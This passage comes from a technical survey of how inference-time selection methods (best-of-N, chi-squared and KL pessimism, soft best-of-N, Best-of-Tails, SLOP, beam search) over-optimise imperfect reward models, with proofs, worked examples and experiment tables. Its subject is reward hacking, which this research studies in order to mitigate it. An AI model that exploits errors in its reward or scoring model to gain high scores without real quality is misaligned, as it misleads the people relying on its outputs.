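One term arises because the scores may underrate the good policy π* by up to √(C* · ε²). Another arises because the penalty lowers the score of π* by about β · C*/2. The last arises because the scores may overrate the policy the algorithm chooses by up to √(C · ε²), where C is that policy's coverage coefficient. The penalty also lowers that policy's score by about β · C/2, and √(C · ε²) can exceed β · C/2 by at most ε²/(2β), whatever C is.

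Setting β = ε/√C* makes all three terms equal to √(C* · ε²), which matches the lower bound up to a constant. In the example, this gives β = 0.044 and an expected true reward of 0.60, compared with 0.70 for always returning answer 3. Calculating this β requires C* and ε, which a user normally doesn't know. Huang and colleagues still count the guarantee as progress, because best-of-N can't match it with any N, even when C* and ε are known.

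N does not appear in the bound, so the algorithm is scaling-monotonic. Results can still get worse as N grows if they start out better than the bound guarantees, but they cannot become worse than the bound. The algorithm also needs more samples than a well-tuned best-of-N, on the order of 1/ε instead of 1/ε^(2/3). This larger sample requirement is provably unavoidable, since with fewer than about 1/ε samples every algorithm has a regret of at least about 1/N on some problem.

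### Why a KL penalty is weaker

Replacing the chi-squared divergence with the KL divergence, the usual penalty in training, gives the exponential rule that reward-guided decoding aims for:

new probability ∝ base probability · exp(score / β).

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) calls selection by this exponential rule optimistic and by the linear rule pessimistic. The table shows both rules applied to the example, assuming enough samples to follow each rule exactly.

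| Rule | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 (error) | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 19% | 1% | 0.41 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.05 | 0% | 32% | 59% | 9% | 0.60 |
| KL, β = 0.05 | 0% | 1% | 4% | 95% | 0.04 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.2 | 0% | 53% | 43% | 4% | 0.62 |
| KL, β = 0.2 | 9% | 40% | 42% | 10% | 0.55 |
| Best-of-7 | 1% | 20% | 72% | 7% | 0.63 |
| Best-of-500 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0.00 |

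At β = 0.05, raising the score from 0.7 to 1.0 multiplies the KL rule's weight by e⁶, or about 400, which easily outweighs the base model's 19-to-1 preference for answer 3. The chi-squared rule's weight only roughly triples, from 3.08 to 9.08, so answer 3 remains over six times as likely as the error.

Switching from always returning answer 3 to always returning answer 4 raises the score by 0.3. At β = 0.05, the switch raises the KL penalty by only 0.15, which is less than the gain, but raises the chi-squared penalty by 2.4, which is far more. The KL penalty stays low even for an extremely rare answer because of the logarithm in the KL divergence. In general, the chi-squared rule multiplies an answer's probability by at most 1 + R/β, which is 21 here, while the KL rule's factor can approach e^(R/β), or about 485 million.

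A KL penalty can still be interpreted as pessimistic. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, point out that choosing answers with this penalty maximises the worst-case reward over a certain set of possible errors in the scores. Within that set, the reward model can overrate an answer of base probability p by at most β · log(1/p). For answer 4, this limit is 0.23 at β = 0.05 and 0.92 at β = 0.2. The actual error is 1, so at β = 0.05 the penalty guards only against errors less than a quarter that size.

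When each method uses its best setting in this example, best-of-N reaches 0.63, the chi-squared rule 0.62, and the KL rule 0.55. The chi-squared rule's advantage over best-of-N is that it is less sensitive to the choice of setting. It stays above 0.60 for every β from 0.05 to 0.2, while best-of-N falls from 0.63 at N = 7 to 0.26 at N = 100.

Sampling exactly from the KL rule can also take on the order of e^(R/β) candidates. A common approximation, soft best-of-N, applies the soft selection described earlier to the scores themselves. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) finds in theory and experiments that this smoothing reduces reward hacking, especially when the reward model is poor.

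### The same penalty in training

The chi-squared rule comes from earlier work on training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Let z be the ratio of the trained model's probability for an answer to the base model's. DPO treats β · log z as the answer's reward and fits it to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. Chi-squared preference optimisation, introduced in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), replaces log z with z + log z and clips extreme differences.

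The added z corresponds to a chi-squared penalty, and log z to the KL penalty already present in DPO. The logarithm remains because a pure chi-squared penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the derivation. Adding z greatly reduces how far a high reward can move the model. Apart from a constant for each prompt, a reward of 12.3β raises a response's probability tenfold under the new method and 220,000-fold under DPO.

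They prove that the number of comparisons the method needs grows with the coverage coefficient of the policy it has to match. For DPO, the number depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. A small example shows why. A base model gives a mediocre answer half the time and gives each of two rare answers, one excellent and one worthless, with probability 1/(2n). A dataset of n comparisons may well contain neither rare answer, so the fitted reward can confuse them.

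The new method then gives the worthless answer a probability of at most about 1/(βn). With β near 1/√n, the amount by which it does worse than always giving the mediocre answer shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. No value of β works well for DPO here, because a β below 1/(2 log n) gives the worthless answer far too much probability, and a larger β keeps the model too close to the base model.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for another training method, PEPO, when the numbers of prompts and answers are finite. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) provides some experimental support from ordinary reinforcement learning. In environments known to be prone to reward hacking, a chi-squared penalty often gave a higher true reward than a KL penalty, and its results tended to depend less on the penalty's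 strength.

Applying the penalty during search instead of training removes an approximation, because the program can sample almost exactly from the ideal policy for one prompt instead of adjusting a network's weights towards it. But the guarantee for training assumes that the reward model was trained on comparisons of the base model's own answers, which may not be true of an off-the-shelf reward model.

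### Experiments with four reward models

Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K, on 512 problems from MATH, and on the college mathematics and chemistry questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They generated about 20,000 answers to each prompt and drew 50 random subsets of up to 8,192 answers for the comparisons. The reward models were OASST (1.4 billion parameters, built on Pythia), Gemma-RM (2 billion), Llama-RM (3 billion) and ArmoRM (8 billion).

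The table shows the relative change in GSM8K accuracy at N = 8,192, compared with a single sample from the base model. "Pessimistic" is InferenceTimePessimism with the best β.

| Base model | OASST, pessimistic | OASST, best-of-N | ArmoRM, pessimistic | ArmoRM, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +0.9% | −5.6% | +12.4% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | +0.3% | −3.1% | +4.8% | +5.9% |
| Llama 3 3B | +5.2% | −4.4% | +29.7% | +30.5% |
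| Mistral 7B | +4.2% | −12.1% | +53.2% | +63.7% |

With OASST, the weakest reward model, best-of-N was less accurate than a single sample for every base model. The pessimistic rule prevented this loss, but its gains over a single sample were small, and for the two Phi models they were within one standard error of zero. Switching from OASST to ArmoRM improved accuracy much more than changing the selection rule did.

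With ArmoRM, best-of-N had a higher average than the pessimistic rule for all four base models. The difference for Mistral was over ten percentage points, with standard errors of about 1.8. The other tasks follow a similar pattern. Of 11 pairings of base model and task, the pessimistic rule did better in 10 with OASST, 10 with Gemma-RM, 4 with Llama-RM and 4 with ArmoRM. Many of these differences are too small to be statistically significant, particularly on MMLU, where the standard errors are often above five points.

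The score distributions suggest why the ranking reverses. For one GSM8K problem, Huang and colleagues plotted the ArmoRM scores of correct and incorrect answers by Gemma 2 2B. The highest-scoring answer was correct, so best-of-N with enough samples would always be right, and a penalty on high scores could only do harm.

These comparisons give the pessimistic rule an advantage, because they use its best β but fix N at a very large value for best-of-N. Huang and colleagues report that best-of-N performed about as well when N was properly tuned. They attribute this to the tasks being scored as right or wrong, a case in which their theory predicts that best-of-N is near-optimal. They expect a larger gap on tasks such as judging whole proofs, but did not test any. Results from a trial on 128 open-ended requests from AlpacaEval 2.0 were too noisy to show which method was better.

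The evidence is better on the no-decline test. With a tuned β, accuracy essentially never fell as N grew, even with OASST, where the accuracy of best-of-N clearly declined. Other values of β also reduced the decline, but avoiding it entirely usually took tuning. At small β and small N, the program sometimes accepted no candidate and fell back on best-of-N, which caused a slight dip in accuracy.

### Similarity to the other candidates

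An older method measures closeness to the base model by comparing the candidates with one another. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, select the answer with the highest value of

score + β · (average similarity to the N candidates),

where similarity is the cosine between the embeddings of two answers. A large β favours the most typical candidate, and β = 0 gives plain best-of-N. Unlike in InferenceTimePessimism, the weight of an answer depends on its content as well as its score, so the rule can tell apart a typical and an unusual answer with the same score.

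The experiments used up to 128 candidates per prompt, with requests from AlpacaFarm and helpfulness and harmlessness prompts from Anthropic. Three weak reward models scored the candidates, and a stronger one, Eurus, supplied the true reward. On AlpacaFarm, the weak models' scores had rank correlations of only 0.32 to 0.40 with those of Eurus. The regularised rule beat both best-of-N and selection by similarity alone in most settings. The best β ranged from 0.05 to 20 depending on the reward model and the data, but as few as ten prompts with known true rewards were enough to find a good value.

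Jinnai and colleagues also tried subtracting a KL penalty from each candidate's score, but in most cases this did not improve on best-of-N. When a rule has to return a single answer, the penalty is the negative logarithm of that answer's probability under the base model. It treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as different answers. It also varies widely between ordinary samples, ranging from 627 to 5,870 across 128 answers to one question about Broadway actors. Every additional token adds to it, so it probably acts largely as a penalty on length.

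Ichihara and colleagues found that best-of-N with a simple adjustment for sentence length did about as well as the earlier regularised versions, or better. Some of the benefit of staying close to the base model may therefore come from correcting a length bias in the reward model, which a developer could measure and remove directly.

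## How much pessimism is too much

A cautious rule that avoids overrated answers also misses some answers that deserve their high scores. The chi-squared rule of Huang and colleagues seems to have done this with the reward model ArmoRM. Sriraman and Block argue that even the theoretical case for the rule depends on how one measures quality.

### Measuring quality by win rate

Sriraman and Block replace both the expected true reward and the squared error that Huang and colleagues used. They measure quality by the win rate against a random answer from the base model, counting a tie as half a win. They measure error by the pairwise error, which is the share of pairs of base-model answers that the reward model puts in the wrong order. They point out that reward models are trained on comparisons, not on numerical true rewards. Squared error also depends on the scale of the scores, so multiplying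 every score by ten changes it without changing the pairwise error or the answer that best-of-N returns.

They also measure the distance between a good policy π* and the base model π differently. The excess at level M is

E(M) = average over π of max(0, π*(y | x) / π(y | x) − M).

It is zero if π* never makes any answer more than M times as likely as the base model does. With pairwise error ε, they prove for best-of-N that

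regret ≲ N · ε · log(1/ε) + E(N / log(1/ε)),

where regret is now the shortfall in win rate. The first term is the cost of exploiting errors and grows with N, while the second is the cost of not finding good answers. They also prove that every algorithm has a regret of at least about the minimum over M of M · ε + E(M) on some problem. Best-of-N with the right N matches this up to a logarithmic factor.

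This is consistent with the earlier theorem, because Huang and colleagues proved their lower bound with problems in which a few rare answers have far higher reward than the rest and the reward model scores them inaccurately. Missing such an answer lowers expected reward a lot but win rate only a little, because a win counts the same however much better the answer is. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small regret in expected reward. Win rate suits a choice between drafts of an email better than it suits medical advice, where a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one can both lose the same comparison.

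The bound is also loose at realistic error rates. The largest reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues agreed with about 71% of human comparisons of summaries. If the other 29% were all errors, N · ε would exceed 1, the largest possible regret in win rate, at N = 4. Some of those disagreements are noise in the human labels, so the true error is smaller. The theorems are still more useful for identifying which rules are safe in the worst case than for predicting how well a particular search will do.

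### Keeping the top fraction

Best-of-N still declines if N is too large, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant. The program draws N answers and returns one at random from the N/M with the highest scores. With N = 1,000 and M = 5, it picks at random among the best 200. No answer becomes more than about M times as likely as under the base model, and the regret is at most on the order of

E(M) + M · ε + 1/N.

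Only the last term contains N, and it shrinks, so a larger N can't make the guarantee worse.

The four-answer example from the discussion of the chi-squared rule shows how the rules differ. The third answer is the best, but the reward model gives its top score to the fourth, which is worthless and makes up 1% of the base model's answers. The pairwise error is 2%. The table gives each rule's win rate at its best setting, assuming enough samples to follow the rule exactly. In the last column, the scores and true rewards of the first three answers are divided by 100 without changing their order.

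| Rule | Original scores | First three divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-9 | 79% | 79% |
| Chi-squared rule, best β | 75% | 50% |
| Random choice from the top fifth | 86% | 86% |
| Always the third answer | 90% | 90% |

After the division, the worthless answer's score is over 140 times the next highest. The chi-squared rule uses the size of the scores, so any preference for high scores now mostly favours the worthless answer, and the rule does best by not selecting at all. It falls short of always returning the third answer by about nine times as much as the top-fraction rule does. Sriraman and Block prove that this ratio can be arbitrarily large, even with the best β.

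If the reward model ranks the top fifth of answers correctly, the top-fraction rule discards that ranking by choosing among them at random. M still has to be tuned, and the rule doesn't filter out an error common enough to fill the top fraction. Sriraman and Block ran no experiments, and they expect best-of-N to remain the dominant method where a decline at large N is not a concern. Their guarantees also weaken when the win rate is measured against a different model, by a factor that depends on how much more likely that model is than the base model to produce some answers.

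### Soft best-of-N and HedgeTune

Soft best-of-N, the approximation to the KL rule mentioned earlier, picks candidate i with probability proportional to exp(λ · rᵢ), where rᵢ is its score. Suppose three candidates score 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0. At λ = 5, their chances are 10%, 16% and 74%. At λ = 20, the method picks the last one 99.7% of the time, so it behaves almost like plain best-of-N.

Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune finds the best λ or N from a set of answers with both a score and a known true reward. It converts the scores to quantiles and looks for the setting at which slightly stronger selection no longer raises the average true reward. For soft best-of-N, this is where score and true reward have zero covariance among the answers the rule would pick. While the covariance is positive, shifting probability towards higher scores still raises the average true reward.

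In Khalaf and colleagues' simplest example, the true reward at quantile u is proportional to u¹² · (1 − u) and peaks at 1 near the 92nd percentile. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then proportional to N / ((N + 12)(N + 13)). It rises from 0.19 at N = 1 to 0.68 at N = 12 or 13, then drops to 0.32 at N = 80. HedgeTune finds this peak exactly. The calculation is harder for soft best-of-N, and they report that simple estimates were numerically unstable.

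HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the true reward of best-of-N has at most one turning point as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose 30% of answers are correct in the lower half of the scores, 70% between the 50th and 95th percentiles, 20% between the 95th and 99.99th, and 70% above the 99.99th. By the formula for V(N) given earlier, accuracy rises from 48% at N = 1 to 58% at N = 4, falls to 21% at N = 100, and rises again to 70% at N = 100,000, so it has more than one turning point. The theorem needs a condition like that of Gui and colleagues, who assume that quality changes direction only once as the score rises. Without such a condition, a search for the point of zero gain may stop at the wrong turning point.

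Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-N on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They corrupted the highest scores so that better summaries scored lower. Even when they corrupted only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with the best λ did about 10% better than best-of-N from about N = 50 onwards. But this compares the two methods at the same N, and best-of-N could also have been run with a smaller N.

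A second experiment compared the two methods more fairly. It used reward models of 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, with and without 25% label noise, and λ was chosen by an ordinary search over settings. Where the true reward under best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, soft best-of-N reached the same peak and then stayed almost flat, which protected against choosing N too large. In some runs the true reward fell from the start, and the best choice was not to use the reward model. In others, with noisy labels, it fell or stayed flat at small and medium N and rose at larger N, so a user who tested only small values of N would have stopped too soon.

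### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-N has two settings, N and λ. Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which has one, μ. For each prompt, it draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many candidates. With μ = 9, it uses ten candidates on average.

The random count makes Best-of-Poisson closely resemble the exponential rule produced by a KL penalty. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and both rules have the same average score, their KL divergences from the base model differ by at most 0.007. The program can therefore approximate any strength of KL penalty without training a new model. However, Best-of-Poisson does not prevent reward hacking. Its true reward also rose and then fell in the Reddit experiment, so μ, like N, needs tuning on known true rewards.

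### Best-of-Tails

Using one λ or N for all prompts makes the search too pessimistic on some and not pessimistic enough on others. Hsu and colleagues set the strength of pessimism separately for each prompt, using only the scores of its candidates. They scale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that the share of answers within a distance u of the top score is about u^(1/κ). With κ = 0.2, one answer in 100,000 comes within 0.1 of the top score, and with κ = 5, 63% do. Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, but their scores are bounded, so the term does not refer to rare but enormous errors, as it did in the earlier results on reward hacking.

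The program estimates κ with the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values. It takes the K highest scores, where K is about √N, and averages

log((1 − next score below them) / (1 − score)).

Suppose the three highest scores are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90, and the fourth is 0.80. The estimate is then 1.46. If the scores are 0.40, 0.38, 0.35 and 0.30, it is 0.12. The program turns the estimate into an order α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median of κ over many prompts, and weights each candidate by

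[1 + (α − 1) · r/λ]^(1/(α − 1)).

As α approaches 1, the weight approaches the exponential weight of soft best-of-N. At α = 2, it rises linearly with the score. With κ₀ = 0.5, α is 1.75 for the first prompt and 1.19 for the second.

The argument for this choice uses an upper bound on regret. When many answers score near the maximum, stronger selection gains little and mainly increases exposure to errors, but when high scores are rare, weak selection seldom finds a high-scoring answer.

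Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU with three base models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, four reward models, and N up to 1,024. Best-of-N and soft best-of-N often declined at large N, while the pessimistic rule levelled off early. They report that Best-of-Tails beat every alternative for Mistral with Gemma-RM on MATH, matched best-of-N for Llama with Llama-RM on MMLU, and settled near the pessimistic rule for Gemma with Gemma-RM on GSM8K. They give these results as curves, not as a table of accuracies.

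The pessimistic end of the published formula is weaker than the chi-squared rule of Huang and colleagues because it omits that rule's threshold, below which an answer is never returned. At α = 2, an answer scoring 0.7 is at least 70% as likely to be returned as one scoring 1.0, however small λ is. If the pessimistic baseline used the same formula, this weakness could explain why the baseline levelled off so early.

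Best-of-Tails computes α without true rewards, but it requires κ₀, K, λ and the highest possible score, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that κ₀ and K require validation. The estimate of κ is also noisy, with a standard error of about κ/√K, which is 18% of κ at N = 1,024 and 38% at N = 49.

A deeper problem is that scores alone are not enough to identify which high scores are wrong. A rare excellent answer and a rare overrated one can have the same score, and the program will then choose the same α for both. The method works only if the shape of the score distribution correlates with the reward model's reliability. Gui and colleagues tested a related measure, the spread of the top scores, and found that it did not identify the pairings in which a cap on N would help.

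### SLOP

The methods above change how much a search trusts one reward model. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, also adjust how much it trusts the base model. They sample answers with probability proportional to

π(y | x)^α · exp(β · r(x, y)).

Here α acts as an inverse temperature. Values above 1 favour answers to which the base model assigns high probability, and a value of 0 removes the base model's influence. Adding more models gives a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP, in which each model's score or log-probability has its own weight. The program draws candidates from one of the models and applies soft best-of-N to the weighted sum. With N candidates, the KL divergence between the ideal distribution and the result shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

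The weights, which may be negative, are fitted by gradient ascent on the expected true reward, using 200 questions with known answers. In a test on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with pictures, Wang and colleagues paired the 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA-1.5 with an artificial scorer whose accuracy they could set. LLaVA alone was right 63.4% of the time when sampled and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer. Below 40% accuracy, roughly the rate of guessing, the scorer favored wrong answers more often than chance, so a negative β made its scores useful. HedgeTune, which keeps α at 1 and β at 0 or above, could only ignore the scorer.

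On GSM8K, four small language models scored each answer by its average log-probability per token, without a trained reward model. The table gives average accuracy for 20 to 200 candidates on the 1,119 questions not used for tuning.

| Model that wrote the answers | One sample | Best-of-N with the best scorer | Highest SLOP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
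| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

The calibrated weights improved the three weaker models by one to three points over the strongest version of best-of-N, but did not improve Phi. For Gemma and Qwen2, Phi's scores received by far the largest weight. Yet a single sample from Phi was more accurate than any selection from the other models' answers, so a user with access to Phi would get better answers by generating them with Phi.

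Wang and colleagues also tried computing the weights from the averages and correlations of the models' scores on correct and incorrect answers, which still requires the 200 labelled questions. This method did nearly as well as gradient ascent for Qwen3, but for Gemma it gave 43.4%, no better than a single sample.

### Pessimism's Paradox

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that a more conservative model was easier to harm by later training against a reward model. They trained Qwen3 14B with DPO on human-style preference data, setting the penalty for departing from the original model at 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38. They then trained each version further on GSM8K prompts against the average score from three reward models with 1.7 billion parameters. They measured damage by adding up, over the run, how far the growth in score exceeded the growth in accuracy. The totals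 were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, respectively.

One paper proposes that a strong penalty makes the model's answers less varied, so that they fall where the reward models disagree and training exploits the disagreement. Disagreement did rise, from 1.80 to 2.09. But the variety of the models' output, measured by entropy, was almost the same at all three penalty strengths, and the most conservative model's answers were closer to the reward models' training data. The proof in the paper's appendix also has entropy rising with the penalty, the opposite of the proposition it is meant to support.

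The damage figures are also fragile. Sahoo and colleagues report only one figure for each of the three strengths, and three figures would fall in a given order by chance one time in six. The measure divides both score and accuracy by their starting values, and in one run the difference between the two reached about minus three million, which suggests a starting value near zero. Most differences were negative, but only positive ones count towards the total. The second-stage penalty also increased with the first-stage penalty, so the three runs differed in more than their starting point.

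The experiment provides little evidence about search, because search changes no weights and only chooses among answers the base model generates. At most, it is a reason to retest a reward model after retraining the base model, because the candidate answers will have changed.

### Choosing a smaller N instead

Any adaptive method has to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N, which needs no new algorithm and generates fewer candidates. So far there is little evidence of a large advantage. In the experiments with trained reward models, soft best-of-N matched the peak performance of best-of-N but did not exceed it. In the audit by Gui and colleagues, capping N worked about as well as soft selection. Huang and colleagues found that their chi-squared rule did about as well as best-of-N with a tuned N.

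| Method | Needs in advance | As N grows beyond the best value for best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Known true rewards, to choose N | Can decline |
| Top fraction | Known true rewards, to choose M | Guarantee does not worsen |
| Soft best-of-N | Known true rewards, to choose λ | Almost flat in tests with a tuned λ |
| Best-of-Tails | Score range, κ₀, K and λ | Held up in tests to N = 1,024 |
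| SLOP | 200 labelled questions and several models' scores | Mostly improved in tests to N = 200 |

A smaller N is not always as good. In the four-answer example, best-of-9 sometimes misses the third answer and sometimes draws the worthless one. The top-fraction rule uses many samples to control both risks, and it wins 86% of comparisons, compared with 79% for best-of-9. A single N also cannot suit prompts that need very different amounts of search. When several scorers are available, choosing N does not combine them, and SLOP gained most from combining them.

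Methods that tune on true rewards depend on the number of labelled examples. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. Testing every setting on the same questions reduces the error when comparing them, but a one-point difference will often still be noise. A collapse like the one on BigBench-Hard would be obvious from far fewer examples.

Without any true rewards, a user has to assume something about the reward model's errors. Khalaf and colleagues suggest labeling a calibration set once with a stronger but more compute-intensive reward model, or with a language model as judge. This is practical when the stronger judge is too slow to score every candidate in daily use. But if both the original reward model and the stronger judge overrate padded answers, more search will appear to keep helping, and the calibration will set the pessimism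 too low.

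## Pessimism in step-by-step search

The selection rules described so far mostly choose among finished answers. Beam search and tree search apply a reward or value model after every step, so an error in that model has many more chances to affect the result.

### Many decisions by one scorer

Suppose a solution has ten steps, and a program writes four candidates for each step and keeps the one with the highest score. This takes about as much text as best-of-4. But best-of-4 can raise an answer's probability to at most four times the base model's, while step-by-step selection can raise it by a factor of up to 4¹⁰, or about a million. Step-by-step search can therefore find a correct solution that the base model almost never writes, or a wrong one whose steps all score too high. Per-step limits on departure from the base model also compound, so a cap of two per step still allows a factor of 1,024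 over ten steps.

The risk of pruning every good path also grows with the number of steps. If each round of pruning has a 97% chance of keeping at least one path that could still succeed, the chance that such a path survives is 74% after ten rounds and 40% after thirty. Keeping more paths helps, but it helps less if they all branch from the same early step.

A wider beam also gives the scorer more candidates to overrate. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* derives a maximum useful beam width that grows exponentially with (Δ/σ)², where Δ is the quality gap between correct and incorrect paths and σ is the noise in the scores. A rough calculation suggests why. The largest of k independent Gaussian errors is around σ · √(2 ln k), which reaches Δ when k is about exp(Δ²/2σ²), or 7 paths if Δ is 2σ and 90 if Δ is 3σ. This assumes one correct path among a growing number of wrong ones. If the number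 of correct paths grew at the same rate, Gaussian errors of equal size would cause no decline, as in the results of Gui and colleagues.

The paper tested three 7-billion-parameter models on 5,975 questions. When the search ranked paths by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, the maximum useful width was 1, so search did not help at any width tested. With a process reward model, the maximum useful width was at the top of the range.

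### Losing to repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with plain repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH, using two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath. The scorers were a process reward model and a value model trained to predict whether a partial solution would end in the right answer. They measured coverage in the repeated-sampling sense, which is the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct.

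The table shows how many percentage points guided search was ahead of repeated sampling with DeepSeekMath. MATH grades its problems from Level 1 (easiest) to Level 5. For the last column, the researchers left Level 5 problems out of the training data.

| Scorer and number of finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
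| Value model, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Guided search did better than repeated sampling when each produced one finished solution, but worse when each produced 32. The losses were generally larger on harder problems, where search is supposed to help most. The comparison even gave search an advantage, because it wrote eight candidate next steps for every path it kept and so generated roughly eight times as much text as repeated sampling for the same number of finished solutions.

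To find the cause, Yu, Li and Wang completed each partial solution 4 or 16 times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with the value model, the search discarded every valid partial solution it had at some step. Choosing partial solutions at random, with a preference for high scores, raised the share of selections that kept a valid partial solution by 2.0 percentage points on GSM8K, 5.4 on MATH, and 10 to 12 on difficulty levels left out of training. The researchers measured this only for single selections and did not rerun whole searches with the random rule.

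Coverage matters most when a program can check every finished solution, as with formal proofs. When a user receives only one answer, its quality also depends on how that answer is chosen, so a loss of coverage does not by itself show that the returned answer gets worse.

### When the returned answer gets worse

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the returned answer directly. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote the solutions, and beam search kept five paths with five candidate steps each. The process reward model's training data came from MATH, so the other four benchmarks tested it outside its training domain.

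| Method | MATH | ScienceQA | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 70.6% | 56.0% | 47.9% |
| Beam search, ranked by step correctness | 77.4% | 44.8% | 46.0% |
| Beam search, ranked by predicted success | 80.1% | 64.8% | 58.7% |
| Majority vote over 25 samples | 76.5% | 63.4% | 56.2% |

Ranking by step correctness used 34 times as many tokens as a single sample and was less accurate on average, partly because a correct step does not always make progress. A second model that predicted eventual success avoided much of the loss in accuracy.

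Fadeeva and colleagues then raised the numbers of paths and candidates together from one to eight, on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. Beam search remained competitive on MATH, but when it ranked by step correctness, its accuracy began to fall at about three paths on ScienceQA and five on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. This decline in true reward occurred at budgets far below the hundreds or thousands of candidates at which best-of-N usually failed.

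The paper's own method proposes one step at a time and accepts it with probability (V · Q)^α, where V is the step's estimated correctness, Q is the predicted chance of eventual success, and α sets how much the scores count. If it rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random, favouring high scores. It writes five solutions this way and takes a majority vote. With α = 10, it averaged 63.1%, compared with 60.7% for the best beam search followed by a vote, but it needed about a third more computation. Its performance held up better than beam search's as the budget grew. The method limits the damage from wrong scores by choosing steps partly at random, without estimating uncertainty.

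### A bonus for exploring and a penalty for choosing

Tree search adds a bonus of α · √(ln(visits to the parent) / visits to the branch) to a branch's average score, while a pessimistic rule subtracts a penalty of λ · u, where u is the estimated uncertainty. The bonus is suitable when more rollouts can remove the uncertainty. More rollouts don't change uncertainty about the scorer, so the penalty is suitable there.

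A search can use both. In the example below, α is 0.5, λ is 1, and u is the disagreement among several reward models about each branch's finished answers.

| | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts so far | 100 | 4 |
| Average score | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Average plus bonus | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| Average after 96 more rollouts of B | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Disagreement among reward models, u | 0.05 | 0.20 |
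| Average minus penalty | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The bonus sends the search to B, which turns out to score higher than A. The penalty then makes the program return an answer from A, because the reward models' scores differ much more for B. Exploring B was still worthwhile, because if its average had settled at 0.85, its cautious value would have been 0.65 and the program would have chosen it.

There is a case for optimism when pruning and pessimism when returning an answer, because dropping a good branch or returning a bad answer is final, whereas keeping a doubtful branch only wastes computation and perhaps a place in the beam. The value of a partial solution falls between these cases, since completing the solution removes doubt about where it leads but not about the model that scores the result.

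### Uncertainty-aware value models

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, tried to reduce pruning errors by making the value model report a range of values. They replaced its last layer with

v = x · b + x · (W + W₀) · ζ,

where x is the embedding of the partial solution, x · b is the usual estimate, and ζ is a list of ten random numbers. W₀ is random and fixed. Training adjusts W to cancel W₀ on familiar inputs, so different draws of ζ give nearly the same value there and more varied values elsewhere. The large network runs only once per candidate, and extra draws take very little computation.

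The search uses Thompson sampling, which is a mild form of optimism. It draws one ζ, keeps the candidate with the highest resulting value, and repeats until it has enough different candidates. If one candidate has an estimated value of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has 0.50 with 0.20, the more uncertain candidate is selected 31% of the time, assuming independent draws. It would always be selected if the search added one standard deviation to each estimate (0.70 against 0.65), and never if it subtracted one (0.30 against 0.55).

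The table gives coverage on GSM8K with Mistral 7B.

| Finished solutions | 1 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 52.9% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary value model | 75.4% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| Uncertainty-aware value model | 67.8% | 87.5% | 90.5% |

Sampling from the range of values removed most of the loss at 16 solutions, but it only caught up with repeated sampling. It also lost 7.6 points with a single solution, where keeping an uncertain path means giving up the best-looking one. Always adding one standard deviation did worse than the ordinary value model, because candidates with extreme uncertainty crowded out the rest. Yu, Li and Wang did not test subtracting a standard deviation.

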